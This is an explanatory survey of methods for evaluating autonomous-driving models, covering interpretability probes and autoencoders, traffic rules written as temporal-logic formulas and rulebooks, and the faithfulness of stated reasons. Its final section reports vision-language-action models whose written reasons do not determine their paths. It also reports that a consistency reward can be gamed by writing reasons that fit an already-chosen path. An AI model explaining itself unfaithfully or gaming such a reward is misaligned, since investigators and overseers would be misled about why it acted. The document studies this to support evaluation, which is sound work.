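The researchers then set three GTRS features to zero in every scene. They chose neuron 177 because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and neurons 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The model's overall driving score on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. Its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, as the model chose more cautious paths.

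Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the gain over the original model was 0.069. A larger autoencoder scored 0.552 with no features removed, which suggests that imperfect reconstruction can also raise the score. The traffic-light score hardly changed, and neuron 58 was not among the three features removed, so the manipulation improved the benchmark result without correcting the shortcut that the researchers had explained best.

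### Decoded, used and safe

An evaluator might want to establish three things about the worker's raised palm, and each needs its own evidence:

| Finding | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The palm can be decoded | Train a probe on frames with and without it | High accuracy on roads that were not in training |
| The planner uses it | Change the feature and rerun the planner | The path changes more than it does after a random change of the same size |
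| The planner uses it safely | Drive the scene at different speeds and distances | The truck stops in time and does not stop for harmless gestures |

A probe can detect information that the driving network does not use, because the probe is a separate component that the researcher adds. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the planner calculates braking from the first alone. If the second is 1 when someone raises a palm and 0 otherwise, a probe can detect the raised palm every time. Deleting the second activation would stop the probe from detecting the palm but would not change the truck's path.

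*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that probes are known to decode information that a model doesn't use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many facts about a puzzle, but removing the directions the probes had found either had little effect on the solutions or had about as much effect as removing random directions.

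Information can also be present in a form that the planner cannot yet use. In *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token*, Babu, Coors and colleagues (2026) studied ORION, a VLA model that passes its whole plan through one list of activations. After the first of 32 layers, a probe could identify the navigation command from this list with 97.7% accuracy, against 16.7% by chance. Frames from the same route could appear in both the training and test data, which may have inflated the figure. But when the researchers fed that early list to ORION's planner, it produced worse paths than it did with the list from before the first layer. The error was lowest, at 2.11 metres, only after the last layer.

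Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest driving example in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They tested Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA model, on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. A probe separated the two kinds of scene almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998 (the probability that it ranks a random scene with the obstacle above a random one without it). Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths entered the space the obstacle occupied.

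The planned distance depended mainly on the vehicle's recent speed. On recorded drives, removing the motion history changed the plan along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Researchers already knew about this shortcut. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues in which removing the perception input hardly changed a planner's open-loop scores. Benchmark designers have responded by removing the easiest scenes. For example, the first version of NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a planner could nearly solve by continuing at constant speed, according to *Driving on Memory* (2026).

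Cercola and colleagues also show that a model can use information about a hazard and still drive unsafely. In 24 closed-loop scenes, the model had to brake for a car that had stopped ahead. It drove about 2 metres per second slower than in runs where the car kept moving, so the stopped car affected its driving, but it still hit the car in 13 scenes.

The researchers then gave the path generator the car's exact position and added a term that pushed paths towards stopping short of it. Collisions fell to zero, with no change to the model's weights. The model could therefore produce safe braking, but the obstacle had too little influence on its plan. An automatic version, which estimated the obstacle's position from the model's activations, worked in new scenes from the same simulator but failed in a second simulator. Even after retraining on the second simulator, it distinguished vehicles from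 empty road better than stopped vehicles from moving ones.

Other experiments have found decoded concepts that affect a model's output. Theodoridis and colleagues pushed activations along the directions their probes had found, and a model that had described a person crossing the road then described the same road without the person. The method failed for walking direction, which the probes had also struggled to read. The pushes changed image descriptions, not driving paths. A strong push can also create activations that never occur in normal operation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore tests whether an intervention still works when it is only as large as the natural difference between two inputs.

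### Tracing a missing object through a VLA model

The methods so far look for a concept at chosen points in a network. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, instead followed a change through the whole of Alpamayo 1, an earlier version of the model that Cercola and colleagues tested. They compared its activations on pairs of street images, one of which lacked a single object. (The section on stated reasons takes up object removal as a test of behaviour.)

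Alpamayo 1 has a vision encoder, a language model and a "trajectory expert" that generates the path. Removing an object made almost no difference to the activations in most of the first half of the language model. After layer 15, the effect was largest for buses, smaller for trucks and close to zero for cars and bicycles. Most differences were tiny by the point where the language model passes its result to the trajectory expert.

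The researchers then sorted the removals by whether the change at this handoff, and the change in the path's accuracy, were above or below their medians:

- In about 33% of cases, both changes were above the median.
- In another 33%, both were below it.
- In 17%, the handoff changed more than the median but the accuracy changed less.
- In 17%, the accuracy changed more than the median although the handoff changed less.

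If the two measures were unrelated, each group would contain 25% of cases. The handoff therefore carries some information about the effect on the path, but an evaluator who monitored only that point would miss many influential objects. Panda and colleagues suggest that some influence bypasses the handoff, and they found that the trajectory expert greatly amplifies small differences. Random variation may also contribute. When they repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the objects that had ranked among a scene's three most influential remained in the top three. They acknowledge that their comparisons show what changes inside the model but not why.

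### Names, missing features and larger models

An autoencoder's features have only numbers, so people have to name them. Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly. These images suggested, for example, that neuron 162 responded to yellow road markings at left turns. Two other features both seemed to represent "vehicle ahead", but they responded to the same car at different moments. Gagvani and colleagues named each of their groups from the 50 scenes that activated it most strongly, or about 0.05% of the validation set. A name chosen this way describes the strongest activations and may not fit weaker ones.

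Visual attribution offers further evidence for a feature's name. It works backwards from a score, dividing it among the neurons in each layer in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels and produces a heatmap of the image. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that these heatmaps can mislead, since a feature may represent weather, lighting or the layout of the whole scene, none of which has a single location. In GTRS, the heatmaps also tended to highlight the centre of the image, whatever the feature represented, because of the structure of the image-processing layers.

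A better check is to change the named object and see whether the feature responds, as Gagvani and colleagues did with traffic lights. The edit has to leave the rest of the scene unchanged. In one of their failed examples, the image editor added a stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

Autoencoders also miss some information. The one Motzkus and Bernhard chose preserved 99.5% of the variance in GTRS's activations, yet inserting it still lowered the driving score, so the missing 0.5% may have mattered. Larger autoencoders can keep more detail, but Motzkus and Bernhard found that they tended to spread one concept over several features and were more likely to memorise individual drives. Gagvani and colleagues left 125 of their 384 features out of the grouping because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes. Excluding these features makes the statistics more reliable,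 but one for a worker's hand signal could easily be among them.

A probe may be enough to detect a concept the evaluator can already name. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting known concepts. The autoencoder is more useful for finding dependencies nobody thought to label, such as the link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score.

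It is uncertain how well these methods will work on larger driving models. The planner in Gagvani and colleagues' study has one camera and no language model. Panda and colleagues tried a technique from language-model research that translates activations into words, but it did not reliably identify objects in Alpamayo 1. The technique sometimes gave "bus" a higher probability after they had removed the bus. Evidence from robotics is more encouraging. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found directions for speed and movement in VLA models and used them to change a robot's behaviour.

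The features found in one model may not carry over to another, even when the method does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot models, points out that an autoencoder trained on one model has its own set of features, which makes concepts hard to compare across models. If a truck maker retrains its network, feature 137 in the old version may have no counterpart in the new one, and the evaluator will have to find and test the braking features again.

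## Checking traffic rules and how they depend on one another

Retraining a network may replace all of its internal features, but it doesn't change the traffic rules the network has to follow. An evaluator who writes those rules as formulas can apply the same formulas to every version of the truck's software and to thousands of recorded or simulated drives.

Traffic rules can depend on one another, as when a worker's signal takes priority over the ban on crossing a solid line. A truck's decision can also depend on a rule, if the truck would have acted differently without it. Evaluators have to check these two kinds of dependence separately, because a truck can comply with a well-ordered set of rules by accident.

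### From legal text to a formula

Suppose the law tells drivers to pass road workers at a safe distance. Before a computer can check this, somebody has to decide what the words mean:

- The distance could start at the truck's side or at its mirrors, which stick out further. The most cautious choice is the shortest gap between any part of the truck and any part of the worker.
- "Safe" has to become a number, such as 1.5 metres.
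- The rule should apply while the truck is passing the worker, and not while it stands in a depot.
- An exception might cover a worker who walks up to the truck after it has stopped.

Evaluators often write the result in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. If d(t) is the gap in metres at time t, the rule becomes:

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(\text{passing}(t)\Rightarrow d(t)\ge 1.5\big)$$

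The operator G means "always", so at every moment from 0 to T, if the truck is passing the worker, the gap must be at least 1.5 metres. Another operator, F, means "eventually" and suits rules such as "return to your lane within ten seconds".

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) translates 24 Chinese traffic laws into formulas of this kind. Under one of these laws, a vehicle that has already crossed the stop line when the light is yellow may continue. The law sets no time limit, so the researchers chose one, and their formula requires a vehicle on the line to be moving within two time steps. The formula also requires the vehicle to continue, while the law only permits it to, so a driver who stopped just past the line would break the formula but not the law as worded here.

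Their program then searched a simulator for scenes in which Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, would break the formulas. Apollo broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the generated tests caused accidents. In one test, it reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and crossed the junction on red. This was a considerable advance over earlier testing programs, which had mostly checked whether a vehicle arrived without a collision. But the researchers treated Apollo as a black box, and their results do not show why it hesitated.

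Many laws are vaguer than the one on yellow lights. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes several ways of choosing a number to represent a vague legal term. For the "sufficient distance" in German law, one group of researchers used court interpretations and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 40 metres at 80 km/h. Another group measured hundreds of human lane changes to find out when a manoeuvre normally counts as interfering with other traffic. A third group allowed 5% above the speed limit because police rarely enforce it more strictly.

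Some of these thresholds have more authority than others. A court's interpretation is evidence of what the law requires, while the habits of drivers or police show only what people tolerate. An evaluator should therefore record the source of each threshold and check whether a slightly different one would reverse the result.

### Measuring how far a truck breaks a rule

STL also assigns each drive a number, its robustness, which is positive if the drive satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, give the standard definitions, which build up the robustness of a long formula from its parts:

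$$\rho(f\ge 0)=f \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi)=-\rho(\varphi) \qquad \rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)=\min\big(\rho(\varphi_1),\rho(\varphi_2)\big)$$

$$\rho(G\,\varphi)=\min_t\,\rho(\varphi,t) \qquad \rho(F\,\varphi)=\max_t\,\rho(\varphi,t)$$

"Not" reverses the sign of a value, and "and" takes the lower of two values. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose the truck passes the worker, and three successive measurements of the gap are 2.1, 1.7 and 1.3 metres. With a required clearance of 1.5 metres, the robustness is:

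$$\rho=\min(2.1-1.5,\ 1.7-1.5,\ 1.3-1.5)=\min(0.6,\ 0.2,\ -0.2)=-0.2\text{ m}$$

The truck broke the rule by 20 centimetres. If the evaluator had chosen a threshold of 1.2 metres, the robustness would have been +0.1 and the truck would have passed.

The minimum ignores duration. A truck that comes within 1.3 metres for a tenth of a second gets the same −0.2 as one that stays there for ten seconds. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a measure that combines the size of a violation with its length. If a rule limits both distance and speed, the evaluator also has to rescale the values first, because the minimum would otherwise compare metres with kilometres per hour.

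A drive satisfies a conditional rule whenever the condition is false, so a truck that never meets a road worker never breaks the clearance rule. A pass rate of 99% means little unless the test report also gives the number of drives in which the truck passed a worker.

With access to the truck's logs, an evaluator can calculate robustness twice, once from an independent measurement of the gap and once from the gap the truck perceived. Suppose the truck recorded 1.6 metres when the true gap was 1.3. Robustness is +0.1 for the recorded gap but −0.2 for the true one. The planner kept to the rule according to the recorded gap, so an engineer should start by looking for the fault in perception.

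### Exceptions and priorities

Engineers have two main ways to deal with a conflict like the one between the worker's signal and the solid line. They can write an exception into the rule about the line, or leave it unchanged and rank it below other rules.

Manas and Paschke, whose work Manas and colleagues summarise, use layers of exceptions. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and a further layer permits it for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. For the roadworks, a similar exception might read:

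$$G\big(\text{crossing line}\Rightarrow \text{waved across}\wedge\text{oncoming lane clear}\big)$$

A truck that crosses as directed then commits no violation. But somebody has to foresee every exception, and Halder and colleagues point out that listing all the possible conflicts between rules is often intractable.

A rulebook instead gives the rules an order of priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule assigns a number to an outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. For a speed limit, the number could be the time the car spent above it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other does, it violates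 some higher-ranked rule less.

In one of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle, but it can swerve across a double solid line. Avoiding a collision ranks above not crossing the line, so the car should swerve. In another, the swerve would cause a collision with an oncoming vehicle. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding other collisions, the car should stay in its lane and hit the obstacle. When the researchers gave both kinds of collision the same rank, their planner chose a different path. An ordering like this is a moral and legal choice, and Censi and colleagues say that national regulators should ideally set it after public debate.

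### Scoring the roadworks

Chang and colleagues turn a rulebook into a single score. Each rule has an error weight of 2^m, where m is the number of lower-priority rules, and a drive's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks.

Suppose the truck's rulebook ranks avoiding people first, obeying the worker second and respecting the solid line third. Each rule's weight is 2 raised to the number of rules below it, so avoiding people has a weight of 2² = 4, obeying the worker 2¹ = 2, and respecting the solid line 2⁰ = 1.

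| What the truck does after the worker waves it across | Avoid people (4) | Obey the worker (2) | Solid line (1) | Error value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses as directed, with enough clearance | Kept | Kept | Broken | 1 |
| Ignores the worker and stays behind the cones | Kept | Broken | Kept | 2 |
| Crosses as directed, but 1.3 metres from the worker | Broken | Kept | Broken | 5 |

Crossing as directed is the best of the three. Because the weights are powers of two, breaking a rule always carries a larger penalty than breaking all the rules below it together (here, 4 versus 2 + 1). Obeying the worker and the line therefore cannot make up for passing too close to a person.

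A worker's signal may make the crossing lawful despite the error value of 1. With the exception from the previous formula, the value would be 0. The rule to obey the worker also needs a condition that the way is clear, because the truck should wait if a bend hides the oncoming lane.

The score also does not reflect the size of a violation. Gaps of 1.49 metres and 10 centimetres both score 5. This limitation comes from using simple weights. Halder and colleagues note that weights which preserve a strict order of priority do not exist in general, but researchers can construct them in special cases, such as when each rule counts only as kept or broken.

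### When the rulebook leaves rules unranked

Those weights assume a complete ranking. A rulebook might also include a rule to stay off the soft verge, ranked below avoiding people but not ranked against the worker's signal or the solid line. Avoiding people would then have three rules below it and a weight of 8. The worker's signal would still have only the solid line below it and keep its weight of 2. The line and the verge would each have a weight of 1.

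If the worker waves the truck past the cones along the verge, driving there breaks only the verge rule and scores 1, while waiting breaks only the rule to obey the worker and scores 2. Driving on the verge therefore gets the better score, although nobody has decided that the worker's signal matters more than the risk of the ground giving way under a 40-tonne truck. The signal has the higher weight only because the solid line ranks below it.

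Neither outcome is better under the original definition of a rulebook. Censi and colleagues include a similar case, in which one path stays in its lane but passes close to an obstacle, and another leaves the lane but gives the obstacle more room. They consider this gap in the ranking useful because it leaves developers free to choose. A planner has to pick one path, so developers add priorities until the order is complete.

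When the rulebook does not rank two paths, an evaluator does not have to choose between them and can instead list the rules each path broke and report the pair as unranked. This also alerts the developer that the software made a choice the rulebook does not determine.

### ScenicRules: ranked rules in simulation

Chang and colleagues used these ideas to build a benchmark of 19 rules, from avoiding pedestrians to keeping passengers comfortable. They calculated that 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. A user can reorder whole groups to suit a situation. For example, making progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty.

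They first checked the ranking against human judgement. In an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenes, people had chosen which of two paths they preferred. The rulebook agreed with the overall human preference in 80.9% of comparisons, close to the 82.3% of a machine-learning model trained on the dataset. Individuals typically agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so neither method could have scored much higher. The comparison left out progress and comfort because the dataset did not support them.

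In one informative disagreement, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook favoured a sudden lane change to increase the clearance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. A rule that only measures distance cannot account for who is at fault.

To test how much the wording of a rule matters, the researchers also changed how the rulebook classifies another vehicle as in front or to the side, using the direction the car was facing instead of its future path. This reversed the preferred path in only 23 comparisons but changed which rule decided the comparison in 251. Agreement with people rose only slightly, from 81.0% to 81.6%. Two versions of a rulebook can therefore produce nearly the same choices for different reasons, and an accuracy figure alone would not show this.

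For the driving tests, Chang and colleagues wrote 200 common scenes and 27 near-accidents, the latter from collision reports filed in California. Each scene is a short program that leaves details such as speeds and distances open. A search then looks for values that make the vehicle break rules, with 30 runs per scene. They tested a simple rule-based planner and a driving policy trained by trial and error:

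| Scenes | Rule-based planner: runs with a violation | Trained policy: runs with a violation | Average error value (rule-based / trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 / 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 / 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 / 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 / 0.105 |

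The error values run from 0, when the vehicle breaks no rule, to 1, when it breaks all of them. The rule-based planner did better in ordinary traffic but worse in near-accidents, which an overall average would have hidden.

The violation rates are less alarming than they sound, because a run counts as a violation if the vehicle breaks any one rule, and some of the rules concern comfort or staying near the centre of the lane. The search was also designed to find violations, so the rates do not estimate how often the vehicles would break rules on a real road. The combinations of broken rules are more useful to an engineer, because they can distinguish failures that need different repairs. In one scene, the tested car drove straight across a junction as an oncoming vehicle turned left. With some starting values it collided, and with others it swerved off the road and avoided the collision.

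### MakSafe: checking a plan before the vehicle follows it

ScenicRules scores a drive after the simulation has finished. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a tree of possible futures, with a branch for each action available to a vehicle, and applies the rule to each branch separately. It represents every vehicle by the stretch of lane the vehicle occupies, and calculates the stretch the vehicle could pass through in the next few seconds.

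Their example rule requires a car to stay at least two seconds from a collision with the vehicle ahead. The car's front bumper is 5 metres from a fork, and the car is travelling at 5 metres per second. Each branch has another vehicle whose rear is half a metre beyond the fork. The vehicle on the left is also travelling at 5 metres per second, and the one on the right at 2 metres per second.

On the right, the car closes a gap of 5.5 metres at 3 metres per second, so it would collide after about 1.8 seconds, which breaks the rule. On the left, the gap stays constant and the car follows the rule. Whether the scene is safe therefore depends on the action. When the researchers slowed the car to 2 metres per second, it no longer reached the fork within two seconds. The program then found no vehicle ahead to check and reported no violation.

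Each check took roughly 23 to 61 microseconds with 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles, so a planner could in principle check many candidate paths before choosing one. The checks are this fast partly because MakSafe makes the strong simplifying assumption that every surrounding vehicle keeps its current acceleration. The program judged one branch safe, but if the vehicle on the left braked at 4 metres per second squared and the car behind held its speed, they would collide after about 1.7 seconds.

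Labzhaniia and colleagues acknowledge that the results hold only under the assumed forecast. They have also not yet modelled curved roads or proved that the program always applies its definitions correctly. (Rulebooks that allow for uncertain predictions belong to the section on uncertainty.)

### Local rules and China's simulation standard

Traffic rules also vary by place. The Chinese law in the *LawBreaker* example lets drivers turn right on red if they do not obstruct anyone. Most US states allow this too, but some countries forbid it. Censi and colleagues suggest starting with a base rulebook and adding local rules and priorities. They warn that, in general, adding a rule preserves the existing order only if the new rule ranks below all the others. A local law that makes a road worker's signal binding would have to rank near the top, so the evaluator would need to repeat earlier comparisons.

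Some researchers instead use a language model to interpret the local law and guide the planner. This avoids writing every formula by hand, but Manas and colleagues caution that the model may produce rules that aren't in the law or interpret exceptions incorrectly. They describe a safer method in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English, and a program converts each sentence into logic in a fixed way.

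In China, the Ministry of Public Security's road safety research centre, Baidu and two other companies drew up a method for testing compliance with traffic rules in simulation. The China Road Traffic Safety Association circulated a draft in April 2025 and published the final standard, *智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统道路通行规定符合性模拟仿真测试要求及方法* (2025), as T/CTS 34—2025 on 5 September 2025. It took effect that day as an association standard, not a law.

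The standard covers 12 categories of driving, including speed, lane changes, giving way and obeying traffic police. Testers choose the items that apply to the vehicle's operating conditions and run each test case at least three times. To pass, the vehicle must not break any traffic rule, cause an accident for which it bears equal or greater responsibility, or create an unreasonable risk, for instance by braking hard unnecessarily. The test report must give the start and end of each violation and the rule concerned.

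Under the draft, assessors would have handled vague rules by using the ministry's digitised traffic code and checking the conclusions by hand. Traffic police would have decided disputed cases. The final text omits all of this, so it is less clear who decides whether a gap was "safe".

The items relevant to the automated truck include driving through roadworks and following a police officer's gestures. The list does not mention hand signals from road workers, but it is open-ended, so a tester could add them. The standard requires records of the vehicle's movement, its distance from lane lines and the information the simulator sent to it, but not the planner's costs or a log of the rules it applied. A pass is therefore evidence that the truck complied with the rules in those simulations, but not that it complied because of them.

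The standard is part of a wider effort in China. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025), a record of a Chinese presentation to a UN working party, the research centre has developed 398 criteria for simulation, test tracks and public roads. Officials were already applying them in a pilot of Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in some conditions but may require a person to take over. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry has separately proposed mandatory safety requirements for automated driving. Public comment closed on 13 April 2026.

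### Testing whether a decision relies on a rule

To find out whether the truck waits because of a worker's raised palm, an evaluator can run a counterfactual test on the rule's condition:

1. Choose a scene in which the palm should be the only reason to wait.
2. Turn the raised palm into a wave, and leave the worker's position, clothing and surroundings unchanged.
3. Run the planner again from the same starting state, several times if its output varies.
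4. Compare the paths, and compare what the planner recorded about the rule.
5. As a control, make a change that should not matter, such as a different jacket colour.

The record depends on the type of planner. Some planners add up penalties for each candidate path, so the evaluator looks for the penalty for disobeying the worker. Others treat a rule as a constraint and remove every path that breaks it. Manas and colleagues describe a planner of this second type that retrieves the local rules and disables overtaking in a no-passing zone. If the evaluator deletes the no-passing sign from the scene, overtaking should reappear among the options.

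Suppose a planner chooses the path with the lowest cost, and waiting costs 4. The worker has raised a palm. The table gives the cost of crossing for a planner that recognises the palm and for one that ignores it:

| Cost of crossing | Recognises palm, van coming | Recognises palm, road clear | Ignores palm, van coming | Ignores palm, road clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming van | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
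| Raised palm | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Solid line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| Decision | Wait | Wait | Wait | Cross |

While the van is coming, both planners wait, so both comply with the worker's signal. But the planner that ignores the palm waits only because of the van, and would cross against the signal if the road were clear.

The van can also lead an evaluator to the opposite mistake, which is to think a working rule has no effect. If the worker lowers the palm while the van is still coming, the cost of crossing falls from 22 to 10 for the planner that recognises a raised palm. That is still more than 4, so the truck keeps waiting. A black-box tester who saw no change in the path might conclude that the planner ignores raised palms. A tester with the cost log can see that the rule was working and that the van alone was enough to make the truck wait. On a clear road,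 lowering the palm cuts the cost from 13 to 1, and the path changes too.

The evaluator needs the planner's own record of the costs and constraints it used to choose the path. A log from a separate compliance monitor cannot replace this record, because the monitor only compares the vehicle's movements with the rules. It might record that the truck crossed a lane boundary by 20 centimetres to avoid an obstacle, which is valuable after an accident, but the entry would be the same whether the planner had factored in the rule or had never represented it.

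A driving system can realistically comply with a traffic rule for the wrong reason. One example is the link in GTRS, discussed earlier, between a car ahead and the traffic-light score. To test for such a shortcut, an evaluator would remove the car and keep the light red, then keep the car and turn the light green. If the score changed with the car instead of the light, that would confirm the shortcut.

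An end-to-end model usually has no separate penalty term for a raised palm and no list of rejected paths. The evaluator can still change the rule's condition and compare the resulting paths, but has to use probes and interventions to look for the cause in the activations. A VLA model's written reasoning can serve as a rule log only if that reasoning affects the path.

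## Checking whether stated reasons determine the driving decision

At the roadworks, a VLA model might write "Cross the solid line because the worker is waving us through" and then plan a path across the line. If the model would have planned the same path after writing any other sentence, an investigator who reads the log after an accident will learn what the truck did but may misunderstand why.

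To test such a sentence, an evaluator can split it into a knowledge chain, the steps from observed evidence, through facts and rules, to an action:

| Step | At the roadworks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The camera frames show a person with a raised arm | Glare hides the arm |
| Fact | A road worker is waving the truck across | The model takes a raised palm for a wave, or mentions a worker who isn't there |
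| Applicable rule | The worker's signal overrides the solid line if the oncoming lane is clear | The model applies the wrong rule or misses the condition |
| Decision | Cross slowly | The decision does not follow from the rule |
| Path | Six seconds of positions leading across the line | The path stays behind the cones, or crosses for some other reason |

The hardest failure to notice is a path that crosses for a reason other than the stated one, because every step looks right. Formal rule checks won't catch it either, because the path complies with the rules.

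VLA models rarely write out the whole chain from fact and rule to decision. For example, "Stop for the pedestrian at the crossing" contains a fact and a decision but leaves out the rule that gives the pedestrian priority, so the evaluator has to supply it.

### Where written chains break

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the links hold. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it generates a path. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge five links in each chain. They first compared its judgments on 100 chains with those of four people, and it agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

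On about 20,000 German driving scenes, the planner had these pass rates after basic training on US data:

| Link | Passed |
|---|---|
| The description fits the camera image | 48.0% |
| The justification follows from the description | 68.5% |
| The decision follows from the justification | 95.1% |
| The path carries out the decision | 60.1% |
| The path fits the justification | 43.2% |
| Overall | 27.7% |

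The decision nearly always followed from the justification, but the text often did not match the image before it or the path after it. Someone who read only the text would therefore see only the most consistent part of the chain.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 by hand and found similar breaks. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, 43 of them because the scene did not support the stated evidence. In one case, the vehicle described as ahead was in the next lane. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

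Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that did not match the reason. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74, so a mismatch between reason and path appears to be a useful warning sign. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates are not estimates of how often the model fails in ordinary driving.

A chain can pass all of these checks and still be misleading. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model may write a consistent chain but compute the vehicle's path without using it.

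### How Alpamayo-R1 writes a reason before a path

Such a route exists in Alpamayo-R1, an earlier member of the same family. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the model plans:

1. It converts camera images and the vehicle's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes a short reason, about 40 tokens long in Nvidia's timing test.
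3. A separate path generator receives Cosmos-Reason's internal results for the images, the motion and the reason. It starts from random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of accelerations and curvatures, which define the path for the next 6.4 seconds.

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, of which writing the reason takes 70. In terms of probabilities, the model works like this:

$$p(\text{reason},\text{path}\mid\text{scene})=p(\text{reason}\mid\text{scene})\cdot p(\text{path}\mid\text{reason},\text{scene})$$

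The last factor is conditioned on both the reason and the scene, so training may produce a path generator that relies on the scene and gives the reason little or no weight. If the path depended on the reason alone, this factor would be p(path | reason), but such a model could hardly drive, because one sentence does not contain the exact position of every cone. A fairer requirement is that the choice between crossing and waiting depends on the reason, while the details of the path come from the images.

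The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other models that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text.

Alpamayo-R1 learned to write reasons from 700,000 labelled video segments. For each one, a person or an AI model such as GPT-5 first identified what in the scene might influence the driver. The labeller then chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and wrote a reason that linked the decision to its causes. The reason could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, which kept later events out of the explanation. But the labeller still had to infer the driver's reason, and *XCoT-VLA* (2026) notes that the same movement can have different causes. A labeller might write that a driver slowed for a cyclist when the driver had slowed for a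 bend, and the model would then learn to write a plausible reason instead of the true one.

Nvidia then trained the model further with rewards. A reward for the quality of the reasoning raised the reasoning's grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of reasons that matched their paths fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Nvidia corrected this by adding a reward for consistency. A program translated each path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate", and compared them with the text. The consistency score rose to 0.85, but a model can also earn this reward by writing reasons that fit the path it would have planned anyway.

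Learning to write reasons improved the driving. In difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.868 metres from the recorded one, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained only on paths. Foutter and colleagues call this kind of reasoning functional, meaning it improves performance, and distinguish it from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models with and without the reward training, and found that the paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

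### Training models with and without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested the value of reasons with ablations, in which researchers remove one ingredient, train the model again and compare the results. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with reasons written by GPT-4.1, and trained versions of a vision-language model on different parts of it. The "priors" in the table are the vehicle's current state, its recent movement and its navigation goal, all supplied as text. The scores are for a three-second plan, and higher is better:

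| Training ingredients | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasons | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasons barely changed the scores, even when the images were removed too. Removing the priors made the scores fall sharply. Song and colleagues concluded that the plan comes mainly from the priors and that the written reasoning is a by-product of training. They call this the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

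A second experiment supports this. The researchers reversed the sideways part of the vehicle's recorded movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and left the images unchanged. The planned path changed direction, but in every sample they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the original direction.

Their measurements of attention, which is how heavily a model weights each part of its input, are more ambiguous. In the final layer, 27% of the path's attention went to the priors, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. The reasoning's share is not negligible, and attention does not measure how much the path would change if the reasoning were different.

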